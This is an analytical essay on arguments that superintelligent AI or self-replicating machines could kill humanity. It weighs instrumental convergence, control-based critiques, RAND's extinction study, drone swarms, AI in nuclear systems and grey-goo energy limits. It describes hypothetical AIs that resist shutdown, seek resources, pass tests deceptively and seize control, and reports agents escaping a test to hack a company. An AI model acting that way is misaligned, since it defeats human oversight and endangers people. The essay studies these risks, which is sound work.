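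Even an AI with a modest goal could keep using more resources. Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can raise the probability that it counted correctly by checking again, and then by building more equipment to check more thoroughly. Each check adds less value than the last but still adds some, so the AI has a reason to continue if no other action would serve its goal better and using resources doesn't count against it. A designer could prevent this by giving the AI a goal that penalizes resource use, or one that is fully satisfied at 99 percent confidence.

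The argument also has a mathematical version. Suppose an AI can reach only one outcome if it lets people switch it off, but can choose among nine others if it stays on. If we pick its ranking of the ten outcomes at random, "switched off" has a 1 in 10 chance of coming first, so nine out of ten random goals favour staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

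In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test this reasoning. He found that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the results give at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. The example of the ten outcomes shows why. Staying on is favoured because it leaves more outcomes open, but killing everyone closes every outcome that has people in it. Whether killing everyone would open more outcomes than it closes depends on the situation and on how one counts. The analysis also assumes random desires, and developers do not pick goals at random.

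David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects to inferring that an AI would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe just because more power would be useful to it. More money would help almost anyone carry out almost any plan, but few people rob banks. The thesis allows for this, since an aim can be useful and still have drawbacks that outweigh its usefulness.

But conscience and the risk of prison stop most people from robbing banks. An AI whose goals gave people no weight would have no conscience about them, and an AI that people could not resist would have no reason to fear punishment. Instrumental convergence is therefore a weak premise when an AI has roughly equal rivals and a much stronger one when it has none. Bostrom himself warned that the presence of other powerful agents might qualify his conclusions in ways nobody yet understood.

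### Superior capability and harm as a precaution

While an AI is weaker than the people around it, cooperating with them may be the best way to reach any goal. Bostrom's AI that calculates pi would behave well for as long as that produced the most decimals, and would stop when it expected to get more by destroying humanity. The argument therefore applies only to an AI that could win a conflict with people and survive without them. If people still ran its power stations and made its computer chips, killing them would soon end its own work, so it would first need machines that could maintain and replace themselves. Bostrom expected a superintelligence without rivals to develop self-replicating spacecraft for its own purposes, so an indifferent AI might build the kind of replicators that other people fear as weapons.

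An AI with that much power seems to have less reason to kill people as a precaution, because it has little to fear from them. The usual reply is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. *Forget woke chatbots*, a summary of a press report, lists this among the grim scenarios Yudkowsky has described.

The reply is a reason for the AI to stop people from building computers, but not necessarily to kill them. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and they are much easier to find and destroy than eight billion people. An AI that gave people no weight would choose between these methods by how much effort they took and how certain they were to work. Killing everyone would be more certain, because survivors could eventually rebuild the factories, but watching the survivors might take a superintelligence very little effort.

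### Harm as a side effect

Russell described how indifference does damage. When a system optimises something that depends on many variables, but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. An AI that maximises computing might control how much land, energy and water it uses and how hot the planet becomes. If its objective includes only the computing, it will choose the plan that produces the most computing, whatever temperature results.

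Waste heat is a good example because the physics is simple. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. *Forget woke chatbots* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that if fusion plants and computing centres expanded without limit, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and must radiate the same amount to keep a steady temperature. A body at temperature T radiates σT⁴ per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 and T is in kelvins. So

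T = (240 / σ)^(1/4) ≈ 255 K

This is the Earth's effective temperature, the one at which it would radiate the right amount if it had no atmosphere. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer because of the greenhouse effect. If machines add 10 percent to the heat, the Earth must radiate 10 percent more:

T = 255 × 1.1^(1/4) ≈ 261 K

That is a rise of about 6 K. If they add as much heat as the Sun supplies, T becomes 255 × 2^(1/4) ≈ 303 K, a rise of about 48 K.

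People now use roughly 20 trillion watts of power, or about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The table below compares this with the heat required.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Watts per square metre | Rise in effective temperature | Multiple of present human energy use | Doublings from today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.4 | 0.6 K | 60 | 6 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 K | 600 | 9 |
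| 100% | 240 | 48 K | 6,000 | 13 |

These rises leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about an extra 4 watts per square metre and, with feedbacks, eventually warms the surface by about 3 K. The 10 percent case adds six times as much heat, so the surface would probably warm by far more than 6 K. In the 100 percent case, the average surface temperature would exceed 60 °C even without feedbacks, and people could not survive outdoors.

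At 2 percent growth a year, energy use doubles about every 35 years, and the 10 percent case is more than three centuries away. If an AI's industry doubled every year from the same starting point, it would reach 10 percent in a little over nine years and 100 percent little more than three years later. People would have only those three years or so to act after the problem became obvious and before it became fatal.

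The example assumes that the heat comes from fusion, fission or power beamed down from space, since solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. An AI would also have reasons to avoid overheating the planet, because computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings, and it might move its industry into space. But if it didn't care what people wanted, it would stop heating the Earth only when the heat began to interfere with its own work, and machines can tolerate temperatures that kill people and crops.

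### Whether sparing people would cost too much

An AI that moved into space could also freeze the Earth by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. It would gain very little by blocking the Earth's share of the sunlight, though, because that share is only about one part in 2.2 billion.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might leave us enough to live on if it cared even slightly whether people survived, even if it didn't love us or share our values, because sparing us would take so little.

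A simple model shows how slight the concern could be. Let the AI's main goal be worth 1 if it uses all the Sun's output, and proportionally less if it uses less. Let the survival of humanity be worth w on the same scale. Leaving the Earth its sunlight costs the AI 1/2,200,000,000, so it spares us if

w > 1/2,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00000000045

If the AI could also use the other stars in the galaxy, of which there are at least 100 billion, the fraction it gave up would be even smaller.

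This model ignores the early period, when the Earth might be all that the AI had. Leaving the Earth alone during that period could slow the AI's expansion, and a long delay might put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Some of the gains from destroying life would be small even then. All living matter contains roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would release about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days. Christiano's argument works only if w is above zero, because a completely indifferent AI (w = 0) would take even that small gain if the burning used less energy than it released.

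Soares doubts that a superintelligence would care even that much, and he and Yudkowsky doubt that slight concern would help. An AI's preferences would probably affect one another, so an AI that liked having people around might edit them to suit its other tastes, as people might edit parasites out of nature if they could. An AI might also care about the wrong thing. One that wanted people to get what they want could grant every wish, including one for the end of humanity. Another might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because there are so many of them.

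So w in the model has to measure the survival of people alive now, on terms they could accept. If the AI instead valued the number of happy minds, it might use our sunlight to run a larger number of artificial ones.

The reply argues more convincingly that we would not get a good future than that we would not survive. In several of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, people stay alive under permanent supervision or in a simulation, which would be terrible but would not be the death of everyone. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, also grants that it "isn't literally impossible" for a superintelligence to value what people need to flourish.

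### Whether power-seeking agents settle into coexistence

Other critics doubt that great power and different goals usually lead to destruction. In nature, species with conflicting interests often help, avoid or ignore one another. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. People could wipe out many kinds of jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else. Criminal gangs and rival companies also tend to divide up a market when fighting until one side is destroyed would do too much damage. These critics add that greater ability would make cooperation and avoidance easier, not just killing, so they see no reason to expect superintelligence to change the usual pattern.

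The examples from human rivalry do not fit well. Gangs and companies coexist largely because each can hurt the other, and the argument from superintelligence assumes that people could not hurt the AI. Animals that people ignore are a better comparison. We have left most ocean plankton alone, but we have driven many forest species to extinction by clearing land for farms, usually without wishing to harm them. The outcome depends on whether the stronger party wants the space and materials that the weaker one needs. An AI that only wanted to master Go might need little of either, unless it kept adding computers to improve its play, as instrumental convergence predicts.

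Nor does it follow that if ability makes every option cheaper, their relative appeal stays the same. Suppose that removing people costs an AI an amount K once, while living beside them costs c a year after subtracting any benefit they provide. Over t years, removal is cheaper if

K < c × t

An AI that planned millions of years ahead could prefer to remove people even if c were tiny. If people helped the AI more than they hindered it, c would be negative and the AI would have a reason to keep them.

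Much therefore depends on whether people would be useful to the AI. Economists point out that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but this principle assumes that each already accepts the other's property. It does not guarantee that the stronger party will gain more from trade than from seizure, or that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks did the same work for less. The horses that remain are kept largely because people like them.

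Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement. They imagine an AI that values symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical and make a lot of wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical or into a better wheel factory. Even if it needed people, it might treat them the way farmers treat chickens, which people have bred to grow so much breast meat that some cannot walk. Being useful to an AI might therefore save us for a time, but we would fare much better if it valued us.

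### What the argument establishes

If all five steps hold, people should expect the first superintelligence to kill them, even if its makers are careful and kind and the AI has no wish to harm anyone. They should also expect the AI to behave well until it has enough power to do otherwise. The steps don't establish when anyone will build such an AI, or whether anyone can.

The argument depends most on the claim that the AI's goal will include no concern for people. Suppose engineers built an equally capable AI whose goal was to protect people. The orthogonality thesis would still be true, and the AI would still have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, but it would use them to protect us. A small error in the claim about the AI's goal would also matter more than one elsewhere in the argument, since even a very slight concern of the right kind might be enough to keep people alive.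 Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers using present methods are very unlikely to produce even that much concern, and their confidence about this is the main reason they are confident in the conclusion.

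## The case that neither scenario is realistic

Some sceptics say that the scenarios are impossible, and others that they could happen but are too remote to plan for. A third group takes no position on the odds but says that other dangers deserve the attention. These claims need separate answers, because showing that a killer replicator is fifty years away does not show that it is impossible, and a threat can be quite possible and still deserve less money than nuclear war.

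### Whether the scenarios are impossible

Bacteria replicate themselves, and von Neumann showed that the logic also works for machines, so a claim that self-replicating machines are impossible has to be about a particular design. The chemist Richard Smalley, for instance, thought that chemistry ruled out Drexler's molecular assemblers.

The best-developed case against superintelligence is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to keep improving, but they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and argue that people who fear it confuse intelligence with power. Intelligence is the ability to do tasks well, while power is the ability to change the world, which also takes money, machines, access and other people's cooperation. Modern humans can alter the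 climate and their ancestors could not, although their brains are much the same. Modern humans gained that power through knowledge, tools and institutions, and AI adds to those tools.

On this view, a capable AI becomes dangerous only if it gains power. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could prevent this, so they want to give the AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the AI from gaining power by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and staying able to shut it down. They also expect companies to try an AI on minor work before trusting it with anything important, so an AI that would destroy the world to make paperclips should fail at a much smaller job first.

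However, an AI clever enough to be dangerous might recognise the tests and pass them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the dismissal of superintelligence and the claim that controlling an AI is enough without giving it good goals. An AI might also take access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got onto the internet during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Their hacking skill gave them access to other people's computers, but this is still far from controlling power stations or chip factories. The distinction between intelligence and power is sound and helps identify where people could stop a dangerous AI, but they may not do so.

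### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

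Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the team expected a cataclysm that some people would survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not cover all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible route. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. With a world population of 8.2 billion, leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors would require a death rate of at least

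1 − 5,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 99.99994%

The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would have more trouble reaching communities that cut themselves off, as some surely would.

The last route was geoengineering. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave people nowhere to live. The AI would have to organise this production without international monitors stopping it.

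Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need for any of these plans: extinction as an objective, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to continue after society collapsed. The team thought that a plan would fail if any of them was missing. They had set out to show that extinction was impossible and found that it would be very hard, but they did not rule it out, because someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

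The requirement for an objective applies better to a hostile AI than to an indifferent one. Vermeer writes that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable for a secret plan to poison the atmosphere. But an indifferent AI's factories might give off the same gases as waste. The AI would still have to be strong enough to stop people from shutting them down.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone quickly, because it could take control first and then take as long as it liked. Taking control might not require many deaths. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the country's population of 9 million. The reply also criticises RAND for considering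 only three methods, since a superintelligence might think of others.

Rotterdam is a limited comparison because the German army had already invaded and had soldiers and officials who could run the country afterwards. An AI would need people or robots to do that. But the objection about time is a good one, because RAND's survivors are safe only if they can hide or recover, and an AI in lasting control could keep looking for them. The dispute therefore depends on whether an AI could gain that much power.

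### Whether the danger is too remote to plan for

Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has a working prototype of his replicator, and a sceptic can fairly ask why governments should prepare for it. (Germs are again the exception.)

For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor base the claim on the history of earlier technologies. They distinguish between inventing a method, such as the language model, developing products that use it, and adopting those products. Each step has its own speed limit. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers, not just replace the steam engine with a motor. Rules and the need for evidence slow adoption further in hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give people time to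 notice problems and respond.

Slow adoption protects less against the two threats than it seems to. A terrorist can misuse an AI that hospitals do not yet trust, and an AI can escape from a laboratory before anyone adopts it. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, also points out that AI could arrive gradually at first and still be unlike past technologies.

Kapoor and Narayanan changed part of their view because of the events of 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, which is when the attack on Hugging Face happened. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how unevenly AI improves and so how quickly it could become good at hacking. They now want urgent action on AI-driven cyberattacks.

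They have kept the rest of the argument. They say known methods of control would have prevented the attack, though more capable agents will need better ones. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment, the work of giving AI systems the right goals. They also think the incidents support their view that danger will grow gradually. The agents misbehaved while they were still far from being able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, so the public learned of the problem early.

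This last inference is weaker than it looks, because people can learn only from the incidents they detect. The public record would look the same if some agents had successfully hidden their actions. The incidents show that warnings can come before a catastrophe, but not that every dangerous system will give one.

Joshua Joseph, a scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubts that people could always act on a warning. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he explains that shutting down a rogue agent means tracing the harm to it, finding the computers it runs on and having a way to force their owners to switch them off. Each step is harder if the agent runs in several countries. Some security experts doubt that self-copying AI programs would spread that far.

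Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm. They prefer it to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which would make the world depend on those few making no serious mistakes. Better software security and surveillance for new diseases help against attackers whether or not they use AI. In RAND's scenarios, these measures would also make extinction less likely, because an attacker would have to defeat every refuge.

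Resilience has a limit, because nobody recovers from extinction. It also takes time to build. If a defence takes ten years to prepare and the first clear warning of an attack comes three years before it, a government that waits for the warning will finish seven years too late. Planning can therefore make sense even for a remote danger, though this is a better argument for cheap preparations than for stopping AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures would do great damage if AI turns out to be controllable.

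### Whether drone swarms could kill on a global scale

The first threat is closer to existing technology if the weapons are drones. Drones do not copy themselves, so an attacker would have to manufacture every one, and the threat depends on whether factories could make enough.

In a chapter written in 2022 for *The Era of Global Risk*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke concluded that swarms of autonomous drones were not yet a global catastrophic risk. They set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Turchin asked what it would take for drones to kill everyone. Much of the disagreement comes from these different thresholds.

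| | Maas and colleagues | Turchin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths considered | At least 1 million | About 10 billion (everyone, rounded up) |
| Price per drone | $100, an estimate they take from Anthony Aguirre | Under $10, perhaps about $1 |
| Success rate | 50 percent, also from Aguirre | Close to 100 percent against most people |
| Production | 82,000 military drones bought in the 2020s; 5 million consumer drones sold in 2020 | 67 million consumer drones sold in 2021, doubling every two years |

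Turchin reached his price by assuming that a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for such a weapon, or $10 for each of 10 billion drones. He also used a rule that costs fall sevenfold when production rises a thousandfold, or about 18 percent with each doubling. If a drone costs just under $10 to make in bulk now, it could cost about $1.30 after a thousandfold increase in production.

His production forecast was much too high. Maas and colleagues report consumer drone sales of about 5 million in 2020 and forecast only 9.6 million for 2030. But their figures for military drones were much too low. In late 2025 the US Army Secretary, Daniel Driscoll, said that Ukraine and Russia were each making roughly 4 million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. At that rate, Ukraine alone would make 82,000 drones, their forecast for the whole decade, in about eight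 days. Ukrainian officials planned for higher output in 2026, but actual output may fall short.

If Aguirre is right and half of the drones each kill one person, a million deaths would take 2 million drones, or six months of Ukrainian production. The drones would cost $200 million at $100 each, and doubling that to pay for delivery brings the total to $400 million.

Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, and a hit does not always kill. If one drone in 20 killed someone and each cost $500, a million deaths would take 20 million drones and $10 billion, not counting delivery. Civilians would be easier to kill than soldiers, and autonomous drones would be harder to jam, so the number of drones needed could be much lower.

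The difficulty of making enough drones is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss an attack on this scale by a major state. The difficulty of delivering them is a better reason, because most of these drones fly a few tens of kilometres at best and still need a human pilot for much of the flight, while the threshold requires deaths across several regions. By Turchin's own estimate, a billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes and need cargo ships to carry them.

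Existing industry is far from able to build enough drones to kill everyone. If Ukraine, Russia and China together made 16 million drones a year, making 10 billion would take 625 years. Turchin himself thought drones alone were unlikely to cause extinction, which would require very cheap drones with a range of over 1,000 kilometres, weak defences, a world war or arms race, and a delay in more advanced AI. Since he wrote, AI has improved quickly and the one-dollar drone has not appeared, so such cheap drones now look less likely to arrive before more advanced AI.

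His stronger argument is that governments might build huge swarms of drones to deter one another, as they once built far more nuclear weapons than they needed, and then lose control of them through a mistaken order or a cyberattack. The program that misused them could simply find a person, kill the person and repeat, so it would not take a superintelligence to write it. For the next few years, this is a better reason to worry about drones than the possibility that terrorists will buy millions of them.

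### Why nuclear weapons may be the larger danger

Maas and colleagues also asked why a state would want a swarm for mass killing when it could have a nuclear weapon. A swarm attack that kills 100,000 people would cost $40 million by Aguirre's figures. An American Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million and could kill far more. A swarm might appeal to a state that cannot obtain uranium or plutonium, but adds little to an arsenal that already includes nuclear missiles.

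They considered the combination of AI with those missiles much more dangerous, and identified six ways in which it could make nuclear war more likely:

- A government could let an AI authorise launches or choose targets.
- Faster warfare could leave leaders less time to check an alarm.
- AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as the power grid.
- False information made with AI could mislead leaders in a crisis.
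- Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command systems.
- AI could help a state find its enemy's hidden submarines, which would make a surprise attack more tempting.

None of these needs a new weapon or an AI with aims of its own. The weapons exist, and an American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people. AI only has to make their use a little more likely. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance over 50 years would be about 39 percent. If AI raised the yearly chance to 1.1 percent, the total would be about 42 percent. (The 1 percent is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure.)

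Few governments seem interested in letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and American officials have said that a human will always take part in the decision. This does little to reduce the risk from the other five routes. When the chapter appeared, there was no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyberweapons. The attack on Hugging Face makes the cyberattack route more credible, although nuclear command systems should be much better protected than Hugging Face was.

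People who fear superintelligence can accept all of this and still disagree about priorities. RAND's team thought that some people would probably survive even a full nuclear war, while an AI in lasting control might leave no survivors. Someone who cares mainly about deaths in the next few decades has good reason to put nuclear war first, but that may not be true for someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives.

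### Whether the scenarios distract from nearer harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does and makes companies look less to blame than they are. This claim does not depend on the odds of catastrophe. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. A company that confined its agents poorly may prefer the public to talk about the agents. In Jotwell, where legal scholars review one another's work, a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that their argument does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

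Turchin reports that some people in AI safety made the same argument about the campaign against killer drones, which they saw as a distraction from self-improving AI. Both sides assume that attention is limited and that one cause takes it from another. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms. But the surveys measured what people worried about, not how parliaments and research funders spend their time and money, where distraction would do the most damage.

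Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety, all of which would be worth having even if AI never threatened humanity. The main disagreement is over whether to stop AI development. Vermeer opposes stopping it because people would lose large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Supporters of a pause reply that it would only delay those benefits, while extinction would end them permanently. But people might die during a pause from diseases that AI would have cured, so the choice depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether a pause would make it less likely.

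## Whether physical machines can copy themselves in the open

Von Neumann's scheme works for a machine that has a supply of finished parts. A replicator loose in a forest or an ocean would have to find or make its own parts, as bacteria do. The open questions are whether people could build such a machine and how fast it could spread.

### What a replicator needs outside a factory

A machine that copies itself in the open has to meet six requirements:

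- It needs a source of energy, such as sunlight or fuel that it collects.
- It needs raw materials, which it must separate from whatever mixture it finds.
- It or its copies must move, or growth will stop when the local supply runs out.
- It must assemble every part of itself precisely, including the parts that do the assembling.
- It must control errors well enough for most of its copies to work.
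- It must survive weather, ultraviolet light, microbes and people who are trying to destroy it.

A machine that copies itself atom by atom would need strict error control. Suppose a replicator places 70 million atoms one at a time, each placement goes wrong with probability e, and any mistake ruins the copy. A copy then works with probability (1 − e)^70,000,000. For half of the copies to work, e can be no more than about one in 100 million. A design with spare parts could tolerate more mistakes, but it would have more atoms to place.

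Existing machines meet some of these requirements separately:

| | Energy | Raw materials | Movement | Assembly of itself | Error control | Survival outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solar-powered Mars rover | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, if left alone |
| Cornell University's robot made of cubes (2005) | No | No | Partly | Only from ready-made cubes | No | No |
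| Medical microrobot | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Microscope that places atoms | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

The Cornell robot could build a copy of itself from cubes in a few minutes, but people had to supply the cubes, each with its own motor and computer chip. Medical microrobots depend on magnetic fields, light, ultrasound or chemical fuel, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, and living cells remain the only known self-replicators. Combining all the abilities a self-replicator needs may be harder than achieving any one of them. In a passage reprinted by Freitas and Merkle, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology points out that grey goo would need all its abilities in one small package, where the instructions alone would take up a lot of room.

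Bacteria also show that replication in the open has limits. If a bacterium and its descendants divided every 20 minutes without any shortage, they would outweigh all other life after about 102 doublings, or 34 hours. This has not happened in more than three billion years, because bacteria run out of food, compete with one another and fall prey to viruses and other microbes. An artificial replicator would face shortages too, but rivals and predators might do little to limit it.

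### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas calculated what would limit such a machine if someone managed to build it. His smallest replicator has two robot arms, a simple computer and about 70 million atoms, and it copies itself in about 100 seconds. He put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10^15 kilograms, of which 23 percent is carbon. Starting from a single replicator, turning all that carbon into machines would take about 109 doublings, or about three hours.

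He then considered what would slow the process down. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about 23 days to spread around the world from one place, though an attacker could release them in many places at once. Shortages of particular elements could matter more. Some of the designs he examined were up to 8 percent sulphur by weight, compared with about 0.2 percent for the human body, so a lack of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. At that speed, 109 doublings would take about five days.

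Heat is a stricter limit. Breaking chemical bonds and forming new ones releases waste heat, which would warm the Earth just as an AI's fusion plants would. Freitas's formula for the shortest time in which replicators could consume the biosphere without heating the Earth above a temperature T is

t = (E × M) / (2.8 × 10^7 × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10^17)

E is the energy cost per kilogram and M is the mass of living matter. The first term in the denominator is the heat the Earth radiates at temperature T, in watts, and the second is the sunlight it absorbs. The difference is the heat the replicators can add. Freitas left out the greenhouse effect and assumed that the Earth absorbs all the sunlight that reaches it, so the Earth in his model starts at 281 K.

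For E he used 100 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's estimate for chemical processes that nobody has designed to save energy. The total energy is then

E × M = 10^8 × 5 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^23 joules

If the Earth warms by 4 °C, to 285 K, the replicators can release about 9.7 × 10^15 watts. So

t = 5 × 10^23 / (9.7 × 10^15) ≈ 5.1 × 10^7 seconds

Even this slow process, which would take about 20 months, would release heat more than three times as fast as all living things together use energy. Living things use about 2.8 × 10^15 watts, according to *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components*.

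Replicators that worked faster would make the Earth hotter and so be easier to detect. The same formula gives these times for two energy costs:

| Warming | Time at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Time at 10 megajoules per kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 °C | 20 months | 2 months |
| 19 °C | 3.7 months | 11 days |
| 39 °C | 7 weeks | 5 days |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 16 days | 1.6 days |

(Freitas gives seven months for 19 °C of warming, because there he treats the result of the formula as the time for the last doubling alone and adds as much again for the earlier ones. Counted that way, the 4 °C case would take about 40 months.)

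The heat would begin to slow the replicators long before they had consumed much living matter. In the 19 °C case with the higher energy requirement, this happens when they weigh about 50 million tonnes. That is 0.001 percent of the mass of living things, so they would need about 17 more doublings to consume it all. Freitas concluded that people who monitored for the heat would have time to respond.

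The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that the 20 months apply only to replicators that spread slowly enough to avoid detection, and that people would notice missing cities regardless of temperature readings. He also thought 100 megajoules was too high, because plants use only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture, and an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would try to save energy. At 10 megajoules, Freitas's seven months would fall to about three weeks.

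Freitas's total energy may also be too high. He applied the 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, although he estimated that the carbon in it would yield machines with less than a quarter of its mass. If the figure applies only to the finished machines, the total falls to about 1.15 × 10^23 joules and the 20 months to about four and a half. Burning all living matter would release about 10^23 joules, which would nearly cover the lower total, but a process that needed five times as much would have to get most of its energy from sunlight. More recently, *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* put the carbon in living things at less than half of Freitas's figure, which would also halve his 20 months.

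So the 20-month figure is not a reliable minimum, though the underlying physics is sound. Any machine that turned most of the biosphere into copies of itself within weeks would release enough heat for satellites to detect, unless it used energy far more efficiently than any known design.

Defenders would still have to stop any replicators they detected. One defence Freitas considered was a permanent force of about 10^21 tiny robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Finney pointed out that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the attackers in the same calculation were less efficient than plants. A crude replicator might therefore arrive long before the defence. Freitas had already partly answered this objection by arguing that destroying a complicated machine takes far less energy than building one, so defenders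 would have an advantage if they prepared early.

Heat also gives little warning of two other dangers in the paper. One is an airborne replicator that lives on sunlight and gases from the air. It would add little heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Freitas calculated that it could go from blocking 1 percent of sunlight to nearly all of it in about three and a half hours, although sensitive dust monitors might detect it earlier. The other is a replicator that multiplies quietly and then starts killing. It would not have to consume the biosphere, so an attacker could do enormous damage with a population much too small to warm the planet.

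### Whether chemistry rules out assemblers

Freitas assumed a machine that could put atoms where its designer wanted them. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), thought this was impossible. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's nanometre-sized robots would never arrive.

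Smalley had two main objections. An atom in a chemical reaction interacts with several neighbours, so a robot would need several fingers to control them all, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two. Drexler wrote that his designs had no such fingers. The machines would hold reactive molecules in position, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without further help. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

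Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they work only in water, so a robot that relied on them could not make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If the robot did not rely on enzymes, he said, Drexler would have to explain what new chemistry it used. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices could bring molecules together in a dry factory. This machinery would make the wanted reactions happen in the right place, and would prevent most unwanted ones by keeping the molecules apart until the right moment.

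In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He argued that a robot would need something like an enzyme to guide them, and that the products a simpler tool could make reliably would form "a very, very short list".

Smalley's objection about fingers was wrong, since Drexler had never proposed them. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes need to be surrounded by water. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to defend the claim that controlled chemical synthesis requires water. But Smalley's point about the short list was serious, because Drexler had only calculations, and no experiments, to show how many reactions would work.

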